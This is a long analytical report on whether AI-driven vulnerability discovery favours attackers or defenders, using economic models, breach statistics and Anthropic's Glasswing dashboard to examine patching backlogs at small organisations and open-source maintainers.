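Attackers haven't so far turned every patch into an exploit. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a follow-up to the Epoch AI review he co-wrote, Chauvin compares the roughly 4,000 flaws rated critical in 2025 with the roughly 240 flaws that CISA added that year to its list of exploited flaws. If a critical rating means that a flaw is usable, attackers used about one in seventeen. He thinks they mostly lacked the time to exploit the rest, and expects AI to remove that limit. If he is right, conditions will move from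 those in the milder version of the model towards those in the harsher one.

Using a single q also ignores large differences within an organisation. Schneier (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, separates systems that people can patch from those they can't, such as industrial equipment that its owners rarely update or can't easily modify. A water utility might install nearly every patch on its office computers but almost none on its pumps, so its q for the pumps would be close to zero however diligent its staff were.

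### More places to defend

The models so far measure risk by the number of usable flaws. Other models describe how an attacker and a defender with limited budgets act on those flaws. In a Colonel Blotto game, two sides divide their resources among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys these games, including a weakest-link version in which the defender must win at all n points in a network and the attacker needs only one. The weak link here is a point inside one organisation's network, whereas in Varian's model it is one of several organisations.

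If the defender has budget X and the attacker has budget Y, the defender's chance of staying secure when both play as well as they can is

X/(2nY) if X < nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise.

The attacker spends its whole budget on one point, chosen at random. The defender doesn't know which one, so it has to protect all n points equally, which costs n times as much as protecting one. It does only as well as it would in an ordinary contest against an attacker with n times the money.

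Suppose the attacker has a budget of 1 and the number of points to defend rises from 10 to 20. For a rich defender with a budget of 100, the risk of a breach doubles from 5% to 10%. For a poor defender with a budget of 5, it rises from 75% to 87.5%. Each would have to double its budget to return to its original risk.

The number of points and the attacker's budget appear in the formula only as the product nY, so doubling the budget does as much harm as doubling the number of points. AI could increase both. A newly published flaw adds a point for an operator that leaves it unpatched, and cheaper exploits make the attacker's budget go further. If both doubled, the rich defender's chance of staying secure would fall from 0.95 to 0.80 and the poor one's from 0.25 to about 0.06.

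Larger organisations also have more to defend. A bank with a budget of 100 and 200 points to defend is exactly as insecure as a utility with a budget of 5 and 10 points, because both have the same budget per point. A small organisation with few connections and little software can therefore be more secure than its budget suggests, and disconnecting equipment from the internet helps it in the same way as extra money.

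The game leaves out some things that matter. The attacker has a fixed budget to spend on this one defender and can't pick an easier victim, and whichever side spends more at a point always wins there. Both sides also need to stay within budget only on average, which simplifies the mathematics and somewhat helps the weaker side. The attacker's strategy has some experimental support, however. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) derives the same attack on a single random target in a model where each side pays for the forces it uses. It also describes an experiment the two ran with Roman Sheremeta, in which attackers behaved this way more than 80% of the time. When luck played a larger role, theory predicted that attackers would strike every target, but fewer than 30% of attacks did so, and almost 45% still concentrated on one.

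### Will the flaws run out?

The most hopeful assumption in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is that the number of flaws is fixed, because defenders could then eventually fix them all. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that this assumption is realistic, concluding that "the defects are finite, and we are entering a world where we can finally ..." Mozilla had fixed 22 security flaws in its Firefox browser after scanning it with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It then used an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 more in a single release, Firefox 150.

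Mozilla argues that attackers used to benefit from the gap between the flaws machines could find and those only people could find. An attacker could spend months of expensive human effort to find one flaw, while Firefox's defenders had to cover everything. Cheap machine discovery closes the gap. Mozilla had found no type of flaw that people can detect and Mythos Preview can't, and the model had found no flaw that an elite researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla infers that later models won't uncover new kinds of flaw, at least in software that people designed to be understandable.

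That inference goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from one model's work on one browser. The curl project's experience is a reason to doubt it, since maintainers later confirmed dozens of flaws in code that earlier AI tools had scanned.

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) give conditions under which testers will eventually find and fix every weakness. Their theorem is about attacks on AI systems, but the argument works for any finite list of weaknesses. It assumes that each remaining weakness has at least a chance ε of being found in every round of testing, that every repair works, and that no later change undoes a repair. With N weaknesses, the chance that any remain after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t. For 1,000 weaknesses and a 10% chance of discovery per round, 110 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that none remain.

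If the list of weaknesses never stops growing, the theorem shows only that testers eventually deal with each one, and some may remain at any given moment. Software keeps growing, and Mozilla warns in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs could grow more complex at least as fast as tools get better at finding them. Murphy and Stone cite a similar forecast from Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to lead to "a larger number of more complex products to defend".

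The optimists may still be right even if programmers keep adding new flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a stock of hidden flaws that programmers keep adding to. Suppose they add 10 flaws a month and searchers find 1% of the stock each month. The stock settles at 1,000, where searchers find flaws as fast as programmers add them. If AI raises the discovery rate to 10% a month, the stock settles at 100, and searchers again find 10 a month. In the long run, faster discovery leaves fewer hidden flaws for attackers to find and creates no extra patching work, unless programmers also start adding flaws faster.

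### The years in between

Chauvin expects AI discovery to favour defence in the end, after a rough 2026 and 2027. In the past, he says, attackers and defenders each examined a small part of a vast amount of code and rarely found the same flaws, which he calls "sparse sampling". AI makes dense sampling possible for the first time. His best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code. Developers will also be able to scan new code before releasing it, so fewer flaws will reach users.

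This forecast holds for an operator only if patches reach its machines. Chauvin says this too, and attributes the rough years to slow installation. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla, provided that defenders can patch and get the patches to users quickly. Firefox normally updates itself, so Mozilla can largely meet this condition for its users, but the maker of a pump controller usually can't do the same for its customers.

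The transition lasts longer for operators with less spare capacity. Suppose an operator runs all the software containing the 1,000 hidden flaws in the example, and each flaw needs a separate fix. When AI raises the discovery rate to 10%, searchers find about 100 flaws a month at first, and the number gradually falls back to 10. An operator that can install 60 fixes a month has a backlog that peaks at about 106 after six months and clears after 13. One that can install 20 a month, twice as many as it needed before, has a backlog that peaks at about 580 after 22 months and takes seven and a half years to clear. Chauvin's two rough years would be about right for the first operator and far too short for the second.

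The slower operator has fewer unfixed flaws throughout the transition than it had at the start. When its backlog peaks, it has 780, down from 1,000. But all of the original 1,000 were hidden, while 580 of the 780 are public and have patches that attackers can study. The operator is safer only if making a flaw public doesn't make attackers much more likely to use it against the operator.

These figures exaggerate the work when one update contains many fixes. Installing Firefox 150, for example, removes 271 flaws at once. The figures are more accurate for equipment whose owner has to test every change and wait for a planned shutdown, though even then one shutdown may be enough for several updates.

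*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) also finds that spare patching capacity is decisive. In its model, attackers working on a flaw attract others, so the flaw becomes more dangerous the longer it stays open. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the defenders' discovery rate and their spare patching capacity, which is the capacity left after keeping up with new flaws. In the starting case, the attackers' growth rate is 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20, which results in an average of 34 attacks per flaw.

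Cosandal and colleagues then double the AI capabilities of both sides. Attacker growth rises to 0.55 but discovery only to 0.50, and the average becomes infinite. Patching is no longer the problem, because doubling total capacity multiplies spare capacity by six. A small operator is more likely to get faster discovery without extra capacity to patch. Without that extra capacity, a one-eighth rise from the starting rate at which attackers attract others would be enough to make the average infinite, however fast discovery became.

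The average is infinite because a few flaws stay open for a very long time and the model lets the number of attackers grow without limit, so it shouldn't be read literally. In a second version of the model, where attackers gradually lose interest, the average stays finite. But such long-lived flaws are common in old industrial equipment, so the first version describes a real danger for the equipment's owners.

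A backlog at one operator can also endanger others. Faghani simulates 260 connected systems in which a longer backlog makes a system easier to infect from its neighbours. When discovery ran at eight times its normal speed in a network dominated by a few hubs, his index of overall risk was 0.66 with everyone's repair capacity doubled, 0.83 with connections weakened by 60%, and 0.62 with both. The paper's abstract ranks weaker connections above faster repair in such networks, but faster repair gave the lower risk in these results. Faghani chose the settings for illustration, so the ranking could differ in a real network.

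For equipment that nobody can patch, the transition never ends. With q at zero, the operator is exposed to every flaw that attackers find, and defenders can't reduce that number by searching for flaws themselves. Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on old software of this kind if defenders can find its flaws but not reliably fix them. He suggests AI systems that inspect incoming data and block attacks before they reach the vulnerable program. These would protect the equipment without changing it, but somebody would have to pay for them and run them.

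## Can small organisations still count on attackers ignoring them?

Unfixed flaws do harm only if somebody exploits them. Murphy and Stone think that most poorly defended organisations have escaped serious harm because few attackers have targeted them, and that AI will bring many more attackers.

### Why neglecting security made sense

In the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Companies also tend to raise security spending sharply only after a successful attack. Murphy and Stone infer that managers expect either no attack or little damage from one.

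Most small organisations could reasonably assume that attackers would ignore them, because skilled attackers were scarce. People had to choose the target, write the exploit and find their way around an unfamiliar network. Murphy and Stone cite a RAND study in which turning a vulnerability into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. Even the ransomware gang Conti, which locked victims' files until they paid, had vacancies for trained staff. Many people with the right skills could earn a good living legally, and those who chose crime risked arrest. Attackers therefore had far more possible victims than they had time to attack.

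Waiting for the first attack before spending money is workable only while attacks are rare. If hundreds of organisations suffer attacks in the same year, they will all try to hire from the same small pool of specialists, and replacing old systems can take years even with the right staff.

### What an attack has to earn

An attacker who wants money should attack when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack on a small utility has a 30% chance of yielding $20,000, for an expected payoff of $6,000. The attack isn't worthwhile at a cost of $10,000, but it becomes worthwhile if the cost falls to $1,000. An attack on a large firm might have only a 2% chance of yielding $5 million, but its expected payoff is $100,000, so the firm was already worth attacking when an attack cost $50,000.

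The utility can still make itself unprofitable to attack, but it needs much better defences than before. When an attack cost $10,000, attackers lost money if they succeeded less than half the time. At $1,000, the utility has to keep their success rate below 5%. Backups also help, because a victim that can restore its own files has less reason to pay.

Lower costs alone do not expose the utility if attackers are still short of time. A gang with the staff for one attack a month would make $50,000 after costs from the large firm, but only $5,000 from the utility, even at the lower cost. It would keep choosing large firms as long as it could find them, and would attack the utility only if it could run many more attacks at once.

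Exploits are already cheap to develop. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures from an automated audit of the Linux operating system. Each working exploit cost an average of $359 in model use to develop, or $1,279 for the whole process. OpenAI presents both figures as upper bounds. These exploits give full control of a machine to someone who already has limited access, so they are only one part of an attack. But an exploit can work on many machines with the same flaw, and $1,279 spread over a hundred victims is about $13 each. Most of the remaining cost is the work of attacking each victim.

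### How AI makes attackers less scarce

Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove the scarcity of skilled attackers, partly by doing their work. An AI system can run much of an attack with little supervision, so one person can direct many attacks at once. In tests from 2025, models could already break into some vulnerable systems unaided when given the target and a description of the flaw. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to coach people who lack the skills, which would enlarge the pool of attackers.

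Third, AI makes attackers harder to identify. Investigators look for reused tools, regular working hours and other human habits, and an attack run by AI shows fewer of these. Murphy and Stone expect investigators to find new methods eventually, but think more people will risk launching attacks in the meantime.

This third mechanism probably matters least for established ransomware gangs, which operate openly under their own names. *Ransomware attacks hit SMBs harder than ever* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a rivalry between two of them, Qilin and The Gentlemen. Fear of identification is more likely to deter a newcomer who lives within reach of the police.

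Some attackers may also have deliberately limited the damage they did so that governments would not have to respond. Murphy and Stone doubt that this restraint would last. Restraint is harder to coordinate among more attackers, and attackers can't reliably predict how much damage they will do. The group behind the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

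All three mechanisms require attackers to have access to capable models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and close accounts, but it has no such control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) lists open-source models among the reasons AI attack tools have become so cheap.

Developers can try to make AI models less useful to attackers before releasing them. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that Moonshot, a Chinese company, had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. These scores do not show how the model would perform against a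 real utility. The weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Moonshot can no longer withdraw the model from people who have downloaded it.

### All in or not at all

A short model at the end of Varian's paper suggests that attacks on a given organisation may start abruptly as costs fall. The defender makes an effort x and the attacker an effort y, and the system works with probability P(x − y). The attacker gains w if the system fails and pays d for each unit of effort, so its expected payoff is

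w[1 − P(x − y)] − dy

In Varian's model, the attacker chooses the level of effort at which the gain from one more unit, wP′(x − y), equals its cost, d. Varian concludes that the attacker gives up if the defender has the better benefit-cost ratio, and that otherwise the defender has to make its maximum effort.

The attacker, however, does worst where this condition holds. P is concave, as in Varian's main model, so each extra unit of defence adds less security than the last. An attacker removes the least valuable units of defence first, so each extra unit of attack does more damage than the last. If the first unit of attack is worthwhile, the next is even more so, and the attacker should therefore either not attack at all or attack with full effort.

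The small defender in the earlier two-defender example makes an effort of 1.61, which gives its system a reliability of 0.80. Suppose an attacker gains 10 if the system fails and pays 4 per unit of effort:

| Attacker's effort | Chance that the system fails | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 0.69 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 1.61 | 100% | 3.6 |

Of the three options, the full attack is the best for the attacker and the half-hearted attack is the worst. If effort cost 5 per unit, the full attack would earn slightly less than 2.0, and the attacker would stay out. For the large defender, with an effort of 4.61 and 100 at stake, the attacker would start attacking once the cost fell to about 21.5 per unit. As attacks get cheaper, the large defender therefore becomes a target long before the small one does.

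A small organisation might therefore get no warning before a full-strength attack. Attackers' costs could fall for years without affecting it, until they were low enough to make it worth attacking. Real attackers' costs vary, so attacks across a whole sector would increase more gradually.

### What small defenders gain from AI

Murphy and Stone list four ways AI helps defenders. Software makers can write and test fixes faster and check new code for flaws before releasing it. An organisation can keep an accurate list of its equipment and software, which would probably have revealed the forgotten server that attackers used to break into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. It can also spot suspicious activity on its network, an area where Murphy and Stone expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage.

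Small organisations get the first two benefits when their suppliers deliver the improved software. Murphy and Stone consider these benefits limited for now. Google's Project Zero team reported that software makers fixed 96.9% of the flaws it found within its deadline, so slow repair was not the main problem. Checking new code does not improve the old code that most organisations still run.

Programming languages are much the same everywhere, but every network is different, so each organisation has to fit the tools to its own network. It also has to pay to keep the models running. An organisation without security staff can't easily do either, which is why Murphy and Stone expect it to benefit little.

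Murphy and Stone are probably too pessimistic about the smallest organisations. Equifax was trailing-edge but large, and it had the sprawl of old, home-made systems that makes AI tools hard to install. A five-person clinic that rents all its software online has little to list or monitor, and its suppliers install the patches. Murphy and Stone note that online services get fixes much faster than software that customers run themselves. Their argument fits a small water utility better, since the utility can't rent its pumps and controllers online.

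### When one organisation's defences send attackers to another

Attackers who can't strike everyone have to choose their targets. Grossklags and colleagues model this as a weakest-target game, in which attackers always break into the least protected organisation and leave the others unharmed. That organisation therefore shelters the rest, whereas in a weakest-link system it would endanger them. Grossklags and colleagues suggest that the game fits attackers who have limited skill or don't care whom they hit, such as those who hijack computers to send spam.

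The game has no stable outcome in which each organisation settles on one level of protection. The least protected organisation gains by protecting itself slightly better than the next one, which then has the same reason to overtake it. In equilibrium, organisations choose their levels at random, so none can be sure of being better protected than the others.

This race is very wasteful. In the earlier example, an organisation expects to lose 10 if it does nothing, and full backups cost 6. In equilibrium, each organisation's losses and security spending together average 6, or 60 for a group of ten. A planner could reduce that total to barely more than 6 by leaving one organisation open to attack but buying it full backups, and having the other nine do just enough to be less attractive targets.

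The waste is so large because attackers in this version always succeed against the weakest target. Grossklags and colleagues also study a version in which good protection can stop attackers even at the weakest target. Everyone then protects fully if protection costs each of them no more than backups do. A single organisation with unusually expensive protection, such as the clinic with the unpatchable scanner, is enough to restart the race.

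Bono argues that attackers also consider what a victim is worth, so they may prefer a moderately protected bank to a defenceless shop. In his model, an attacker and a defender both invest in AI. The attacker's investment strengthens its attacks on anyone and also wears down whatever AI defences the target has built. The loss of effectiveness in those defences is the "adversarial discount" of the title. The chance of a breach is

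q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + D)]

where q₀ is the chance without AI on either side, h is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack, and D is the strength of the AI defences that remain.

Suppose q₀ is 10%. A large firm whose AI defences have a strength of 4 then has a 2.2% chance of a breach, and a small organisation with no AI defences has a 10% chance. If attackers double the strength of their attacks and halve the strength of the firm's defences, the large firm's chance rises to 6.9% and the small organisation's to 18.2%. The small organisation's risk rises by about eight percentage points, compared with five for the large firm. But the large firm's risk more than triples, while the small organisation's less than doubles because it had no AI defences to weaken.

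Bono's main result is that defenders can reduce the attacker's advantage from investing in AI by using warning signs at one point to protect others. If a defender has ten points to protect and a fixed capacity to examine alerts, that advantage is ten times as large when each point is watched separately as when every point learns fully from the others. Even 10% learning cuts the factor to about five. Bono extends this reasoning to groups of organisations, arguing that each spends too much on its own defences, because part of the benefit is only that attackers go elsewhere, and too little on sharing warning signs, which helps everyone. Jiang and colleagues credit the model with showing how defence redirects attackers, but Bono's formal results cover a single defender, and he argues the extension to groups only in words.

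Displacement also depends on attackers being scarce. Suppose two utilities are each worth $6,000 to a gang, until one improves its defences and is worth only $2,000. A gang with time for one attack will choose the other utility, but a gang that can launch any number of attacks at $1,000 each will attack both, because both are still profitable. So if AI makes attackers as plentiful as Murphy and Stone expect, a small organisation will no longer be safe just because its neighbours are weaker, but their improvements will also be less likely to divert attacks to it.

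Attackers can also switch from one flaw to another. Jiang and colleagues simulated defenders who couldn't patch everything and had to choose between flaws already known to be under attack and flaws with the highest severity scores. Starting with the flaws under attack worked better when exploits were expensive, while going by severity worked better when exploits were cheap and the scores were accurate. At one intermediate cost, prioritising known attacks did better by 3.0% of total losses in a replay of past attacks, but prioritising severity did better by 4.7% once the simulated attacker could adapt. The costs are artificial, so they can't show which rule is better today. The result does suggest that waiting for evidence of attacks will become worse advice as exploits get cheaper.

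### What the incident figures show

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, of which 7,152 were at small and medium-sized businesses. Its data end in autumn 2025, months before Mythos Preview, so they can show whether attackers used to ignore small organisations, but not what the newest models have changed.

Ransomware gangs were not ignoring small organisations, which made up 96% of ransomware victims according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report*. The report also quotes Verizon's explanation that many attacks are opportunistic and "not so much about industry or the revenue of the victims" as about whether attackers find a way in. Obscurity may have protected small organisations from attacks that took weeks of skilled work, but it did little to prevent attacks that criminals could easily repeat.

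Ransom payments help explain this. In Verizon's data, 31% of ransomware victims paid, and the median payment was $139,875. Very roughly, a successful attack is therefore worth an average of $43,000, though small victims may pay less. At that value, the invented utility would have been worth attacking even if each attempt cost $10,000.

Small organisations make up 96% of victims, but most organisations are small, so this share is a poor measure of the risk to any one of them. If 99% of all organisations were small, a large one would be about four times as likely as a small one to be a victim. A New Zealand government survey, covered in Geekzone's *SME cyber security vulnerability jumps as attacks hit medium-sized businesses hardest* (2026), also suggests that risk rises with size. In the previous six months, 53% of all small and medium-sized businesses had experienced a threat or attack, compared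 with 76% of those with 20 to 49 employees. However, larger businesses may also notice more attacks, and the survey counts threats that came to nothing. Only 43% of the businesses thought they were vulnerable, up from 34% a year earlier, so more than half may still be counting on attackers to ignore them.

It is harder to tell whether attacks on small organisations are increasing. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Small- and Medium-Sized Business Snapshot* (2025) counted 12,195 breaches among organisations of all sizes, nearly double the previous year's total. But Verizon depends on what its contributors send and does not claim that its sample represents all breaches. None of these figures gives a small organisation's yearly chance of a breach, which is the number needed to answer the question.

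Exploited vulnerabilities are the most common known way for attackers to get in, both at small and medium-sized businesses and among organisations of all sizes. At small and medium-sized businesses, 26% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, 13% with the abuse of passwords or other credentials, and 9% with phishing. Among organisations of all sizes, the margin was larger, with vulnerabilities accounting for 31% of breaches and credential abuse for 13%.

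Stolen passwords may play a part in more breaches than the 13% that began with them. In the passage that the Cyber Readiness Institute quotes, 38% of victims had compromised credentials and 29% had unpatched flaws in edge devices, the equipment that connects a network to the internet. These percentages count victims who had each weakness, whereas the 26% and 13% count breaches by how they began. By either measure, an organisation that installed every patch would still be open to many of the attacks that small businesses suffer.

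AI played only a modest part in the rise of vulnerability exploitation up to 2025. Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to defenders falling behind with patches, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, though they expect new AI models to make matters worse. Attackers were already using AI widely, but mostly for familiar work. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware that Verizon observed used techniques with at most one previously known example. Security company Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* likewise finds that AI is speeding up existing methods, and that most successful intrusions still start from preventable weaknesses. This fits Murphy and Stone's first mechanism, since AI would relieve a shortage of skilled people by doing familiar work faster.

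Some attackers are not after money. All the breaches at small and medium-sized businesses in Verizon's data had a financial motive, but 71% of those at utilities of all sizes involved espionage. A foreign government may want access to a utility that could never pay a worthwhile ransom, so being a poor target for criminals does not protect the utility from spies.

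## Are vulnerabilities in shared software being fixed as fast as AI finds them?

Operators can't install a patch until the software's maintainers write one, and so far maintainers are patching far fewer flaws than AI systems are finding.

The best public record is Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6%, according to dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629, or 12%. The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws with no known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three.

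### From candidate to patch

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as "every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, so a candidate may not be a real vulnerability. Six outside firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report. By May, they had reviewed 8% of the 23,019 candidates. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) still described human checking as the company's bottleneck.

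The firms confirmed 91% of the flaws they reviewed in May, but a confirmed flaw doesn't always give maintainers something new to fix. "Confirmed" also covers flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code.

By May, Anthropic had reported only 467 of the 1,726 confirmed flaws to maintainers. Before reporting a flaw, it checks whether a fix already exists and considers how many reports the project is already handling. By November, it had not sent reviewed reports for more than 4,100 confirmed flaws. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real and still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Attackers could also find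 a flaw before Anthropic reports it.

Most reports do not go through the outside review. According to Anthropic's May dashboard, the 1,129 unreviewed reports were sent at the maintainers' request and might contain false positives.

The final step, from 1,596 reports to 97 patches, depends on the maintainers. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The count doesn't show whether anyone has installed the fix.

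### Why the patched share is hard to read

Many of the reports were recent in May, when Anthropic noted that it was still early in the 90 days its policy gives maintainers and said it expected many more patches soon. By November the 90 days had run out for every flaw reported by 22 May, even with the 14-day extension. If all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, which is very unlikely, only 39% of them would have been patched. Anthropic has since removed many reports as duplicates of its own findings, but even if a quarter of the early ones were duplicates, the figure would be at most 53%. So nearly half of the early reports, and probably many more, had no known patch after five months.

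Some of the reports without a patch may never have needed one. curl's maintainers confirmed only five of the 45 unreviewed reports from Anthropic's scanning service as vulnerabilities. If unreviewed reports were confirmed at the same rate everywhere, only about 2,200 of the 5,087 reports would describe vulnerabilities, and maintainers would have patched at most 28% of those. But curl is so heavily audited that it probably has fewer flaws left to find than most projects, so 28% is likely too high.

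Maintainers also fix some flaws without publishing an advisory. Anthropic uses Claude to search for these silent fixes and believes that it misses some.

Severity ratings are another complication, because Claude assigns the first one and tends to rate flaws higher than maintainers do. Outside reviewers examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for 62%. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers 51.3%. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that other models also overrate severity, rating everything critical unless a project tells them what counts as serious.

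Although the severity ratings are doubtful, the May figures suggest that maintainers prioritize the worst flaws. They had patched 14% of the reported flaws that Anthropic classed as high or critical (75 of 530), but only about 2% of the rest. The low overall share is therefore partly a result of sensible priorities. Anthropic also reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably covers only finished patches, so it leaves out the flaws that are taking longest.

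### What the critics say

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He wrote that there was "something fishy about the data that I don't understand", and he criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it while it withheld the details. In the update, Anthropic attributed the low patch count partly to silent fixes and the short time since most reports, and conceded that it was also adding work to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem".

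Anthropic keeps unpatched flaws secret, as is usual in coordinated disclosure, but it publishes a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later reveals a flaw, anyone can check the description against the fingerprint. This makes it hard for Anthropic to rewrite its findings afterwards, but nobody can tell from a fingerprint whether a hidden finding is real, so Schneier's objection still applies on that point until more of the findings become public.

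The most detailed criticism comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes out of 37,966 "reported findings", which would put the patched share at 0.6%. But the 37,966 are candidates, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087 flaws. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and concluded that part of it holds up and part rests on a misreading.

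The number of fixes is less certain. VulnCheck took its figure of 217 from the ledger, while the dashboard shows 629. In September the ledger showed 202 and the dashboard 421, so maintainers patched either 15 or 208 more flaws in the next two months. Garrity, who wrote both of VulnCheck's articles, is right that the records don't match, and Anthropic's published definitions don't explain why. Even by the dashboard's higher count, most reports have no known patch.

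VulnCheck also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, given that the ledger contains 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Anthropic counts a duplicate of a real flaw as real, which partly explains the figure. The percentage is a fair measure of how often Claude's findings about the code are correct, but it overstates how often they are useful to maintainers.

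### The work that reaches maintainers

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to slow down its reports so that they could design patches. But Anthropic is only one source of their work. VulnCheck found 442 CVE entries in 2026 that credit Anthropic. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, reports 88,601 CVE entries by 29 October, up 125% (about 49,000) on a year earlier. The Anthropic entries make up less than 1% of that increase. These figures suggest that slower reporting by Anthropic alone would give maintainers little relief, although the total includes commercial software and AI is not the only possible cause of the rise.

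curl shows what the increase means for a small team. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg's account from May, when reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. Stenberg was working more than ever before, and his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his hours. The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for five weeks in July, as Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) describes. In April, in Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, he had expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities during the year, and by November the team had already confirmed 81.

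Most reports still do not describe vulnerabilities. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's post, puts the confirmed share at 15–16%, so the team reviews about six reports for each vulnerability it confirms. A careful report of a harmless bug can take longer to assess than a report of an obviously invented one.

In his October slides, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security products. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times as much as the scan, before anyone had fixed anything. A better scanner would produce fewer findings, but even with 90% fewer, checking them would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

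Large projects are affected too. In the Linux Foundation survey that Zorz covers, maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that almost a third of incoming code changes were low-quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. Burnout was their main worry. Three in four maintainers now use AI tools to help check submissions.

### Firefox and other well-staffed projects

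Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla employs people to maintain it. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mythos Preview had found 271 of the 423, and Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity.

More than 100 people contributed code. Others sorted the findings, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla also built its own system, based on its existing automated testing equipment, to run the models and reproduce suspected bugs before programmers spent time on them. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* reports that the Firefox organisation essentially had to reprioritise everything to keep up.

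The load per person was not obviously heavier at curl than at Mozilla. By Pinggy's figure of seven maintainers and a little over 30 reports a month, each curl maintainer handles four or five reports a month. Mozilla's 423 fixes among 100 people come to about four each, and a fix is usually more work than a report. But Mozilla could take its programmers off other work for several weeks and keep paying them, whereas a volunteer with a day job can't set that job aside and still be paid.

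Companies fixing their own code have been fast too. Anthropic's customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. At the time, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws on the dashboard. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private disclosure. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though these may be much smaller than a flaw in a widely used program.

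Cornelißen notes that outsiders can't see what Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The dashboard leaves out this work, so it gives too gloomy a picture of software as a whole. It is a better guide to the code that volunteers maintain.

### Who gains from a patch

In Varian's best-shot model, a bank that relies on a free program may have enough at stake to do the security work for everyone. In practice, the bank can search the code for vulnerabilities and write a patch, but only the maintainers can accept the patch into the official version.

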